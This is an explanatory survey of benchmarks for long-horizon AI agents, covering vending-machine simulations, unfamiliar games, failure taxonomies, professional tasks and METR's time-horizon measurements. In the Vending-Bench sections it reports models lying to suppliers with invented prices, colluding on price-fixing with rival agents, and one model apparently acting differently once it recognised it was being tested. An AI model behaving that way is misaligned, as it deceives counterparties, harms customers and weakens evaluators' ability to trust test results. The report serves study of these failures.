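An agent running a shop has far less information than a model solving a Blocksworld puzzle. It doesn't know how many customers a higher price will drive away, and it may wait weeks to find out whether a supplier is reliable. Competitors also respond to what it does. Emails and accounts soon add up to more text than a model can read at once, so the agent has to choose what to write down. In professional work, a client can look at a first draft and ask for something different. Tests with these features are closer to real work than puzzles are, but they make it harder to tell why an agent failed.

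### A vending machine and $500

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether language models can run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine, orders by email, and instructs a second agent to stock the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Each tool call moves the clock forward five minutes to five hours. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's final net worth, which includes unsold stock at its wholesale price.

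Each product has a normal price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. The agent sees none of these numbers. Suppose a drink costs $1 wholesale and sells ten cans a day at $2, and sales fall by 1.5% for every 1% increase in price. Raising the price by 20%, to $2.40, cuts sales to seven cans a day and daily profit from $10 to $9.80. An agent could hardly learn this effect from a few days of sales, which also vary with the weather, the season, the day of the week and chance.

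Backlund and Petersson ran the test five times with each model. For comparison, one person who had never seen the task worked on it for five hours.

| Player | Average final net worth | Lowest | Average items sold | Share of the run before sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 344 | 100% |
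| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 375 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 | 50% |

Sonnet's average was far above the human's result, but it made a profit in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in one. In its best run, it tracked daily sales and found that more people bought drinks at weekends, but it often ordered new stock when it already had some in storage. The human participant said that bankruptcy would have been very unlikely however often they repeated the task, but a single run can't show how much people's results vary.

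#### Deliveries that had not arrived

Most of the breakdowns began with the same small mistake. A supplier's email gave a delivery date, and on the morning of that date the agent assumed the goods had arrived. It told the second agent to stock the machine and received an error because the goods had not come yet. They were due later that day, so waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent instead wrote that it was closing the business. When the $2 daily fee kept leaving its account, it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It put the stolen funds at $24, or twelve days of fees. When an automatic message prompted it to continue, it replied that the business was dead. o3-mini made the same mistake about a delivery and later, for about 1,300 messages, described its tool calls in words instead of making them. Claude 3.5 Haiku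 threatened to sue a supplier that had already delivered, and over successive emails it shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second.

The errors in these failures seem connected. A single false belief led to actions that made sense only if the belief was true, and the record of those actions then filled the text that the model read before its next decision. Self-conditioning, which Sinha and colleagues produced by inserting errors into a model's history, may have contributed, but these runs can't confirm it because nobody altered the histories. Recovery was also possible. After hundreds of useless messages, Gemini 2.0 Flash noticed from the date of an email that its goods had arrived after it tried to stock the machine, and it began selling again.

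#### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson conclude that growing inputs can't be the only cause of the failures. Each model could read only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it could save notes and look them up later. If long inputs caused the failures, performance should have fallen while this window was filling. But Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after its window was full, and across nine models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

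Sonnet's timing is good evidence for that conclusion, because its input had stopped growing weeks before it failed. It is much weaker evidence against forgetting as the cause, since a full context window loses old information with every new message. The low correlation depends on Gemini 2.0 Pro. Without that model, the correlation rises to about 0.81 across the other eight. Gemini 2.0 Pro's average and lowest results are identical, which suggests its figures come from a single run. Nine averages are too few to settle the question.

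A small experiment is more useful because it changed only the size of the context window. GPT-4o mini did worse with larger windows, of up to 60,000 tokens, than with one of 10,000. If the agents' main problem had been seeing too little of their history, the larger windows should have helped. However, the experiment tested only one small model, with five runs at each size, and results varied widely between runs.

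### A year with dishonest suppliers

Andon Labs, which Backlund and Petersson founded, runs *Vending-Bench 2* over a full simulated year and scores only the final bank balance. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, deliveries come late, and customers demand refunds. The agent has better tools for notes and reminders. A run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages and typically 60 to 100 million output tokens.

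The table combines that leaderboard with results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026). Each figure is an average of five or six runs.

| Model | Average final balance |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | $35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $5,422 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 |
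| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 |

These balances aren't comparable with the earlier ones, because Andon Labs changed the suppliers, tools, length and scoring. But Grok's rise from $35 to $10,537 happened entirely on the new version, so it is good evidence of progress. The way agents fail has changed too. In the first version, every model used its tools much less after about 120 days. According to Andon Labs, the best models now work at a steady rate all year, and they stand out for finding good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers. Small differences in the table mean little. For example, Opus 5.5 made about $1,900 less than Opus 5, which is within the margin of about $2,100 given for Opus 5.

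Models that do very well on other tests can do badly here. Claude Fable 5.2 came twelfth in November, according to *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 about an Andon Labs post. The model recognised the test and recalled from the original paper that each product had an elasticity, a reference price and a base level of sales. It suspected a set-up when a supplier failed or a customer complained. It placed only small orders, so it missed the wholesale discounts, and it bargained weakly.

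Fable's suspicions were partly right, since the test does include dishonest suppliers and sudden bankruptcies. Its low rank may show how it acts when it thinks it is being tested, rather than how well it could run a business. Or it may just be a cautious buyer. Giving it the same year of trading in a form it doesn't recognise as a test would help separate these explanations.

Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all lied to suppliers. It counted a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could read or if the model's reasoning showed that it had made the number up. On day 200 of one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had really paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those amounts. Under the agents' instructions, only their bank balance counted. The score measures how well a model increases that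 balance, but a real owner would probably also care about the lies.

#### Competing with other models

In Vending-Bench Arena, agents run vending machines at the same location, and each can cut its prices, trade with its rivals or conspire with them. Unlike chess players, who both see the whole board, the agents know their rivals' plans only from what those rivals choose to write.

GPT-6 Sol won three of four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 and finished with an average of $10,530. Opus averaged $8,094 and Grok $7,930. Competition reduced earnings by 27% for Sol, 25% for Grok and 12% for Opus compared with playing alone. Four games is a small sample, and if the three models were equally good, one of them would still win at least three games about a third of the time. Sol's lead is more convincing because it also earned the most of the three when playing alone.

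An agent's earnings depend on what it is willing to do as well as how capable it is. In each of the six arena games that Opus 5 played, it either suggested fixing prices with its rivals or agreed to do so. Opus 5.5 thought about colluding roughly thirty times and decided against it every time. An agent that turns down a profitable but dishonest agreement will earn less than one that accepts it, even if both understand the market equally well.

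#### Businesses with real customers

Simulated customers follow a formula, which may make them easier to sell to than people. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come up with their own business ideas, such as selling funeral programmes or translations, and try to earn real money. All 15 businesses listed have lost money, between $18 and $503 each, and together they have made 12 sales.

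Many new businesses lose money at first, and no human founders tried the same task with the same budget. Still, the results clearly show that a $15,000 balance in a simulation is a poor predictor of profits elsewhere.

### Games without instructions

Anyone who has read about shops knows the basic idea of Vending-Bench, which is to buy goods and sell them for more. The games in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) have unfamiliar rules. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and receives no instructions, so it must find out what each action does, which object it controls and what counts as winning. The 25 public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), and later levels combine the same mechanics in harder ways.

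People playing for the first time set the standard. If a good human player needs $h$ actions to complete a level and the agent needs $a$, the agent's score for that level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

up to a maximum of 115%. An agent that takes 100 actions where a person took 10 scores 1%, and one that takes twice as many actions as a person scores 25%.

The formula lowers the score equally for exploration and poor execution. Suppose a person needs 20 actions. An agent that spends 20 actions discovering the rules and then plays perfectly in another 20 scores 25%, as does one that guesses the rules at once but takes a route twice as long as necessary. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that thinking does not lower the score, because only actions in the game count. An agent can therefore plan before it moves, if it has understood what is on the grid.

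The same paper argues that perception, not planning, determines how well agents do. That would fit the *ChessQA* experiment, in which models improved when they received a plain list of the pieces. A low score on a visual game may reflect poor perception more than poor strategy.

In a July 2025 preview of the test, more than 1,200 people completed over 3,900 games, most of them successfully. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best AI system scored 12.58%. That system was a network trained by trial and error on images, not a language model, and the preview came before the full benchmark of March 2026. The results show that people find the games manageable, but they don't indicate how well the language models of late 2026 would perform.

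### Computing the best action and choosing another

An agent in an unfamiliar game has to decide when to stop experimenting, just as a shopkeeper with a tolerable supplier has to decide when to stop looking for a better one. The simplest version of this choice is the bandit problem, in which a player repeatedly picks one of several slot machines with unknown average payouts.

A well-known method called UCB (upper confidence bound) gives each machine its average payout so far plus a bonus for uncertainty. In a standard version, the score of machine $i$ after $t$ plays is

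$$\text{UCB}_i=\bar r_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_i}},$$

where $\bar r_i$ is its average payout and $n_i$ is the number of times the player has tried it. Suppose machine A has paid 0.6 on average over 15 plays and machine B has paid 0.5 over five. Their scores are about 1.23 and 1.59, so the method picks B although A has paid better. A third machine that the player has never tried gets an unlimited bonus and comes before both.

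*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) used this method to look for a knowing-doing gap in Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google. The model had to write out the UCB method, calculate the scores and then act on them. The researchers measured what it knew by comparing its scores with the true ones. They then counted its action as optimal if it had the highest score of all, and as greedy if it had the highest score only among the actions the model had already tried. In the example, machine C would be the optimal choice and B the greedy one.

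Gemma 2 could calculate the right scores and then immediately contradict them by picking a familiar action. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, by contrast, models chose bad first moves because they hadn't looked ahead. Gemma 2 is small by current standards, so its result doesn't show how common this failure is in newer agents. But GPT-6 Astra identified the rules in *ICLWorld* far more often than it completed the tasks, which suggests that some gap between knowing and doing remains.

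### Sorting failures into types

*AutoVend* (2026), another test with simulated vending machines, notes that a final score is a poor guide to where an agent went wrong. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) therefore examined whole runs. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks involving websites, computer commands, databases and a simulated two-armed robot. Many began as short tasks that GPT-5-mini could reliably solve, which the researchers lengthened by inserting steps or joining several together.

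They sorted failures into seven types:

- Environment: the agent misses a change or an error message, such as a refused command.
- Instruction: it misreads the task, for instance by putting a block in a matching bowl when the instruction asked for a mismatching one.
- False assumption: it treats a guess as a fact, such as a made-up column name in a database.
- Planning: it leaves out a step or puts steps in the wrong order.
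- Catastrophic forgetting: it ignores an earlier instruction that it can still read.
- Memory limitation: it has lost information that no longer fits in its context.
- Accumulated errors: it treats an early mistake as correct and builds on it.

Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed. Planning errors made up 51% or 57% of the failures, depending on whether one adds up the paper's breakdown by task type or by model.

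| Type of task | Runs | Failures | Share due to planning errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Websites | 767 | 582 | 74.9% |
| Computer commands | 2,146 | 1,282 | 36.7% |
| Databases | 84 | 53 | 79.3% |
| Simulated robot | 135 | 78 | 94.9% |

With the robot, GPT-5-mini succeeded 92.6% of the time on the shortest tasks and 40.7% at the next level. If the longer tasks had contained two independent parts, each as easy as a short task, the expected success rate would have been 86%, so joining tasks evidently creates new difficulties. In one run, the agent tried to pick up a second cube with a gripper that was still holding the first. The robot agents also had to write the whole plan in advance and couldn't correct it, which helps explain why nearly all their failures were planning errors.

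Memory problems accounted for 18.3% of GPT-5-mini's failures but only 2.2% of Claude's. Claude more often overlooked changes in its environment or misread its instructions. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning errors and catastrophic forgetting are the dominant problems, but their detailed figures support only the claim about planning errors. Forgetting and false assumptions together accounted for about 2.5% of GPT-5-mini's failures and 4.4% of Claude's.

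Assigning a cause also takes judgment. In one run on a shopping site, the agent had to report the total of a cancelled order. It found the total, $365.42, and wrote that it would give the answer after visiting another page. It kept leaving without doing so until it reached the 60-step limit. Wang and colleagues present this as accumulated errors, though it could equally be a planning error. A language model labelled nearly all of the failures. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.84 against one person's labels for 40 runs. Agreement between two people was only 0.61, so the percentages make the categories look more clear-cut than they are.

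### Professional work

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, June 2026) tests agents on 1,490 tasks in 55 fields, using the same kinds of software that professionals use. Experts from many occupations supplied the tasks from projects they had already completed, often over days or weeks. One example task is to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which requires tracking the animal, cutting it out and matching the colours.

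Programs score most of the results. A task often begins with a strict condition, such as not letting a cutting tool collide with the workpiece, and an agent that fails it scores zero however good the rest of its work is. The agent therefore has to make open-ended choices while meeting some requirements exactly. The table gives the percentage of public tasks that agents completed in full.

| Harness and model | Easier tasks (67) | One or more from each field (55) | Hardest tasks (38) | All |
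|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 38.1 | 22.7 | 0.0 | 24.0 |
| ALE-Claw, GPT-5.5 | 32.8 | 23.6 | 2.6 | 23.0 |
| Claude Code, Fable 5 | 34.3 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 22.0 |
| OpenClaw, GPT-5.4 | 33.6 | 19.4 | 0.0 | 20.5 |
| Cursor, Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.9 | 20.0 | 2.6 | 20.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.9 | 12.7 | 0.0 | 13.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 13.4 | 3.6 | 0.0 | 7.2 |

A score of 2.6% on the hardest tasks means one task out of 38. Codex with GPT-5.5 averaged 64.7% on the easier tasks when given partial credit, but it finished only 38.1% of them, so it often did much of a job and got some part wrong. Only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit. These results date from mid-2026, and the newest model in them is Fable 5, which Anthropic has since replaced with stronger versions.

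Sun and colleagues examined the failures of Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. They conclude that the agents lacked specialised knowledge and were fairly good at execution. That seems at odds with how well models do on expert exams, and the evidence allows another explanation. The main tool for about a third of the public tasks is a graphical program, yet agents tended to avoid such programs and write scripts instead. An agent that handles menus and windows badly might avoid the program an architect would use, even if it knows which one that is. Asking the same model questions about each task's field would show whether it lacked the knowledge or failed to use it.

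#### Claude Fable 5.2 at work

*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) describes a much newer model. Mollick, a professor of entrepreneurship, had early access to Fable 5.2 and asked it to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 in a year with 20 minutes of human work a month. The model screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It then read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues.

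Mollick would have been impressed by the plan if a team of MBA students had produced it over a semester. But he stopped at a demonstration, partly because he worried that the business would take customers' money and give them too little in return. Some of the infrastructure the plan relied on did not exist yet, and Fable's estimate of the chance of success was 20% to 40%. The case is good evidence that the model can research and design a business, but it doesn't show whether the model can run one.

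Fable also rebuilt a literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, with material on 35 major works. Mollick found no major factual errors and thought the project would have taken people months. He had asked for something fun, but the first version was an accurate, dull fifteen-week course with tests, and the next was a childish game about ringing bells. Fable also wrote confident interpretations of the poems that didn't take into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

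Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model, his own instructions or a difference in taste. One user's projects can't settle that, especially without a human team's work on the same request for comparison. Hong applied a more consistent standard at Epoch AI. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's general index of capabilities, were among the models that fell short of it.

### Training, memory or the harness?

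A model that can prove famous theorems can also write a dull course and fail to notice. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, attributes this to the difference between training and reality, which roboticists call the sim-to-real gap. A simulated robot can practise walking for the equivalent of years in a few hours, and the skill carries over to a real robot because the floor stays still. Hammering a nail is much harder to simulate. If the simulated weight or friction of the hammer is slightly off, the robot may learn a grip that works only in the simulation.

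Lee argues that programming and mathematics are like walking because a model can practise them endlessly in training. Code runs by the same rules in training as in use, and Lean can check a proof automatically, so a developer can reward the model for correct results. But most office work involves other people, whom nobody can simulate well, so Lee doubts that AI will cause massive disruption in other professions in 2027 or 2028.

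The results fit this account fairly well. In *Agents' Last Exam*, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 averaged roughly 55% to 85% in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, but less than 25% in education. Sun and colleagues also suspect that models get more practice with tasks close to programming. Agents can rewrite large programs when existing tests check their work, but no test would have detected that Fable's course was boring.

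But automatic scoring can't be the whole explanation, because programs also score most of *Agents' Last Exam*, and agents completed almost none of its hardest tasks in June. Developers need thousands of varied tasks to train on, and each task in this benchmark took experts days or weeks. Mathematics and programming also have clear goals and an enormous amount of public writing, so models might do well in them even without automatically scored practice.

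Weak memory was a more plausible general explanation for agents' failures in 2025 than it is now. Leading agents keep a simulated business going through tens of millions of tokens, and Claude Sonnet 4 rarely failed for lack of memory in Wang and colleagues' tests. However, GPT-5-mini often did, and the better note-taking tools in Vending-Bench 2 may have helped all the agents. Weak memory also can't easily explain Mollick's complaints, because Fable's first draft was dull before there was a long history to forget.

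The harness can greatly change a model's score. GPT-5.4 completed 7.2% of the public tasks in *Agents' Last Exam* with Codex and 20.5% with OpenClaw. The effect was smaller for GPT-5.5, which scored between 19.1% and 24.0% across five harnesses. Sun and colleagues estimate that, among well-built systems, the choice of model matters about three times as much as the choice of harness. In their comparison, no model completed more than one of the 38 hardest tasks with any harness, so a bad harness can explain a particular low score better than it can explain why models generally find the tasks hard.

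The comparisons of harnesses and memory windows are informative because they keep the model the same and change its surroundings. Nobody has published a similar comparison for training on these tasks. Models from different companies differ in size, data and training methods, so comparing their scores can't isolate the effect of automatically scored practice. A developer could test Lee's explanation by training two copies of a model with the same amount of computation, giving only one such practice, and having people judge both on open-ended work without knowing which was which.

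## Measuring reliability: repeated trials and task length

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the best average in the first version of Vending-Bench, but it made a profit in only three of its five runs. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a shop would want to know how often it fails as well as how much it earns on average. Researchers mostly measure reliability by giving a model the same task several times or by tracking how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The results depend heavily on which tasks they choose.

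### Right once or right every time

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering any question in a test correctly, and its attempts are independent. With four attempts at each question, its expected scores are

$$\text{pass@}4=1-0.1^4=99.99\%,\qquad \text{pass}^4=0.9^4\approx 65.6\%.$$

The same model therefore looks almost perfect if one success is enough, but unreliable if every attempt has to succeed. With ten attempts, pass^k falls to about 35%. Requiring several correct answers magnifies small error rates, as does CipherBank's requirement that every character of a message be correct.

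Real models find some questions harder than others. If $p_i$ is the chance of a correct answer to question $i$ of $N$, then

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right],\qquad \text{pass}^k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i^k.$$

The table shows three models that all average 90% on single attempts.

| How the errors fall | pass@4 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance on every question | 99.99% | 65.6% |
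| Always right on 80% of questions, 50% chance on the rest | 98.75% | 81.25% |
| Always right on 90% of questions, always wrong on the rest | 90% | 90% |

The gap between the two scores is widest when errors are spread evenly across questions, and it disappears when the model always fails the same ones. Repetition helps only with scattered errors. If the first model answered each question three times and gave the majority answer, its accuracy would rise to at least 97.2%, while the third model's would stay at 90%. But the third model may be more useful to someone who knows which questions it gets wrong, because they can rely on all its other answers.

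OpenAI's results for o1 on the AIME exam suggest a mixture of random errors and repeated failures on the same problems. The model averaged 74% with one answer per problem and 83% when the most common of its 64 answers was used. If it had had a 74% chance on every problem, the most common answer would almost always have been right, so many of its errors must have fallen on the same problems.

### Small changes to the question

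A model may also answer one question correctly every time but fail a slightly different version of it. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple turned 100 school mathematics problems from a widely used test into templates and generated 50 versions of each with different names and numbers. Accuracy varied between versions, and for most models it fell when the numbers changed.

Adding an irrelevant remark lowered accuracy more. One problem asks how many kiwis Oliver has after picking 44 on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. The answer is 190. When the problem mentioned that five of Sunday's kiwis were smaller than average, some models subtracted five. Such remarks lowered accuracy by up to 65%, and by 17.5% for o1-preview. Every number in a school problem usually matters, so some of these errors may come from a reasonable guess about what the question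 meant.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test from Google DeepMind, measures consistency across repeated attempts and across versions of a question together. It has 544 questions in 136 families of four versions each. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The strictest score, family pass^4, gives credit for a family only if the model answers all four versions correctly on all four attempts, or 16 correct answers in total.

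The top five of the 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right. Their family pass^4 scores averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. Yet all five scored 100% on family pass@4, the more lenient measure, so they could solve every family. Weaker models were far less consistent. One scored 18.6% on family pass^4 despite a nearly perfect family pass@4 score.

At 97% accuracy, 16 independent answers would all be right about 61% of the time. The leading models got all 16 right much more often than that, so their errors must cluster in certain families. If 3% of all answers are wrong and 14.2% of families contain at least one error, the model gets about one answer in five wrong within those families. These errors are hard to catch in a quick trial because a user who asks once will probably see a correct answer.

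People also make mistakes on easy questions. In a note on time horizons, METR (2026) mentions research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100. At those rates, a person would give 16 correct answers in a row 85% to 92% of the time, about as often as the leading models did. The comparison is rough, because counting mugs in a picture may be harder than the tasks in that research, but it makes 85.8% a weaker sign of unreliability than it first appears.

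#### Questions chosen because a model had failed them

Kelly and colleagues looked for questions that models get wrong. In May and June 2026 they gave each candidate question four times to each of five models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept it only if at least one of the 20 answers was wrong. They also required "shock value", meaning that a failure would look absurd in a model capable of much harder things.

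The scores therefore underestimate how reliable models are on ordinary easy questions. Suppose one easy question in 50 passes this filter, and a newer model answers 97% of those and all of the others correctly. Its accuracy on all easy questions would be 99.94%. Nobody knows what proportion of easy questions actually passes the filter, so the test can't provide an overall error rate.

Selection can also distort comparisons between models. A model that shares the weaknesses of those five will score lower than one with just as many weaknesses of a different kind. But selection can't by itself produce the gap between the lenient and strict scores, because both come from the same questions. The leading models could solve every family, but they didn't do so every time.

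Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and longer reasoning helped far less with pictures than with text and symbols. If a model has misread a picture, as some models misread the board in *ChessQA*, further reasoning may only build on the mistake. The 73% depends on how the test was assembled, since models that often misread pictures would have caused more pictures to be included.

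### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon measures reliability on longer work. It expresses task length in human working time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may spend only a few minutes on a task that takes a person two hours.

The current test, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, which take people from a few seconds to more than 20 hours. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the people who set the human times are professionals with about five years' experience on average. They get roughly the same instructions and tools as the agents and work as fast as they can. METR measures a task's length as the geometric mean of their successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is $\sqrt{1\times4}=2$ hours, compared with an ordinary average of 2.5.

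Each agent makes about six attempts at every task, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure. METR's staff then check suspicious successes for cheating. Finally, METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success $p$ on a task of human length $t$:

$$p(t)=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $h$ is the 50% horizon, since $p=\tfrac12$ when $t=h$. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for $p=0.8$ gives the 80% horizon:

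$$T_{80}=h\left(\tfrac14\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The table includes figures for o3 and GPT-5 from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that reported METR's results when GPT-5 came out. The 80% figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is approximate.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
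| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | a little over 1 h | about 0.1 |

Opus 4.6 could thus do with 80% reliability roughly what Claude 3.7 Sonnet had done with 50% reliability a year earlier.

The newest of these figures are the least certain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. She explains that the test has few very long tasks, and that the human times for those are more often guesses. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its page and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. When an agent succeeds at nearly everything in a test, the results give very little information about where it would start to fail.

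### Why the 80% horizon is so short

The half-life model assumes a constant chance of failure per minute, which predicts an 80% horizon 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. Every ratio in the table is lower. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), likewise found 80% horizons roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons.

In the formula, a ratio of 0.32 gives a slope of about 1.22, and GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 gives a slope of 0.81. Like Ord's Weibull fits, GPT-5's flatter curve predicts more failures on short tasks and more successes on long ones than a constant hazard does. On tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon, GPT-5 would succeed about 36% of the time by METR's curve and 25% of the time with a constant hazard.

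One reason for the flatter curve is that tasks of the same human length can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent. METR found that, among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 solved about a third on every attempt, another third on none, and the rest on some. Its 50% success rate therefore reflects how many tasks it can do more than its chance of solving a particular one. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, it would succeed twice in a row on about 42% of all these tasks, compared with 25% if it had an independent 50% chance on every attempt at every task.

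Such a mixture lowers the ratio even if the hazard is constant within each task. The agent in the earlier example has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. Its 50% horizon is about 49 minutes and its 80% horizon is about 7 minutes, so the ratio is 0.15.

The choice of curve also accounts for some of the difference. METR's formula predicts that a strong agent will almost never fail a very short task, but agents occasionally do, and those failures flatten the whole fitted curve. To measure this effect, METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded at every task under 15 minutes. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better.

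Errors in the human times have a similar effect. If a task listed as 30 minutes really takes three hours, an agent that fails it appears to have failed a short task. When METR tried alternative curves, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 35% and their 80% horizons rose by up to 100%. If both extremes held for Opus 4.6, the ratio of its 80% horizon to its 50% horizon would be about 0.3, close to the constant-hazard prediction. The low ratios are therefore weak evidence against a constant hazard within individual tasks.

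They are also a reason to treat the 80% horizon cautiously. METR (2026) explained in January that a single curve with two adjustable numbers has to fit both easy and hard tasks, so an agent that improves on hard tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) used a more flexible curve that all the models share. It predicted results on unseen tasks better than their baseline, a version of METR's method.

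Their analysis also shows that multiplying human time by the same factor doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with a modest improvement, but it needs a much larger one to go from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was about four minutes, so some of the early progress looks faster than it was. This doesn't weaken the evidence for the rise from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6.

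For many jobs, even 80% reliability is far too low, but METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. It estimates that measuring one would require around 300 very diverse tasks at each length, nearly all free of faults. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

### How long does a task take a person?

The human times in METR's test are estimates, often rough ones. METR found that 80% of individual attempts fall within about three times the true length of a task. According to Nguyen and Fithian, METR relies on an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks because too few people succeeded or the measurements were unusable. The table shows how several changes would affect the 50% horizon. The figures for failed attempts and for a general bias come from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), and the others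 come from METR's March 2026 note.

| Change | Effect on the 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Take failed human attempts into account | 28–47% longer |
| Assume a general bias as large as the differences between people | 2.3 times longer or shorter |
| Correct for random errors in human times | about 30% shorter for leading models, possibly 0–60% |
| Count no task as longer than eight hours | 10–15% shorter for recent models |

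The first change lengthens horizons because METR averages only successful attempts, which leaves out people who gave up after, say, five hours and so showed that the task can take longer than that. Correcting for random errors in the listed times shortens horizons, because the longest listed times are probably the most exaggerated, and a strong agent gets too much credit for solving those tasks.

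METR's professionals also start without knowing the project. An employee who already knows the code would often finish sooner, so a two-hour task in the test is one that takes a new hire or freelancer two hours. An agent that succeeds at it half the time may not be able to replace two hours of an experienced employee's work.

Estimates of the growth rate are much more reliable than estimates of the horizons. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would be too, but the doubling time wouldn't change. ErnestScribbler tried many variations, and none changed the doubling time by more than 10%. Stronger people may have worked on the harder tasks, a possibility that hasn't been tested. That would make long tasks look shorter than they are, compared with short ones, and would distort the trend.

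Even a robust estimate of past growth leaves future growth uncertain. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four plausible growth curves to the data. All four fit equally well, but their forecasts diverge sharply.

### Which tasks count?

METR judges that the choice of tasks creates more uncertainty than the statistics do. About 15% of the tasks are public, and excluding them cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the change comes from a few machine-learning tasks in which the agent must optimise something. Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one that Opus 4.5 had always failed. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 is generally strong at optimisation, so its success may well be genuine, but the horizon estimate still depends heavily on those few tasks.

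An agent's horizon is meaningful only for a stated kind of work, because horizons can differ greatly from one kind to another. METR found that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but that horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because of poor perception. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. In a test of paid freelance programming, OpenAI found no relation between the price of a job and a model's chance of completing it, although expensive jobs presumably take people longer.

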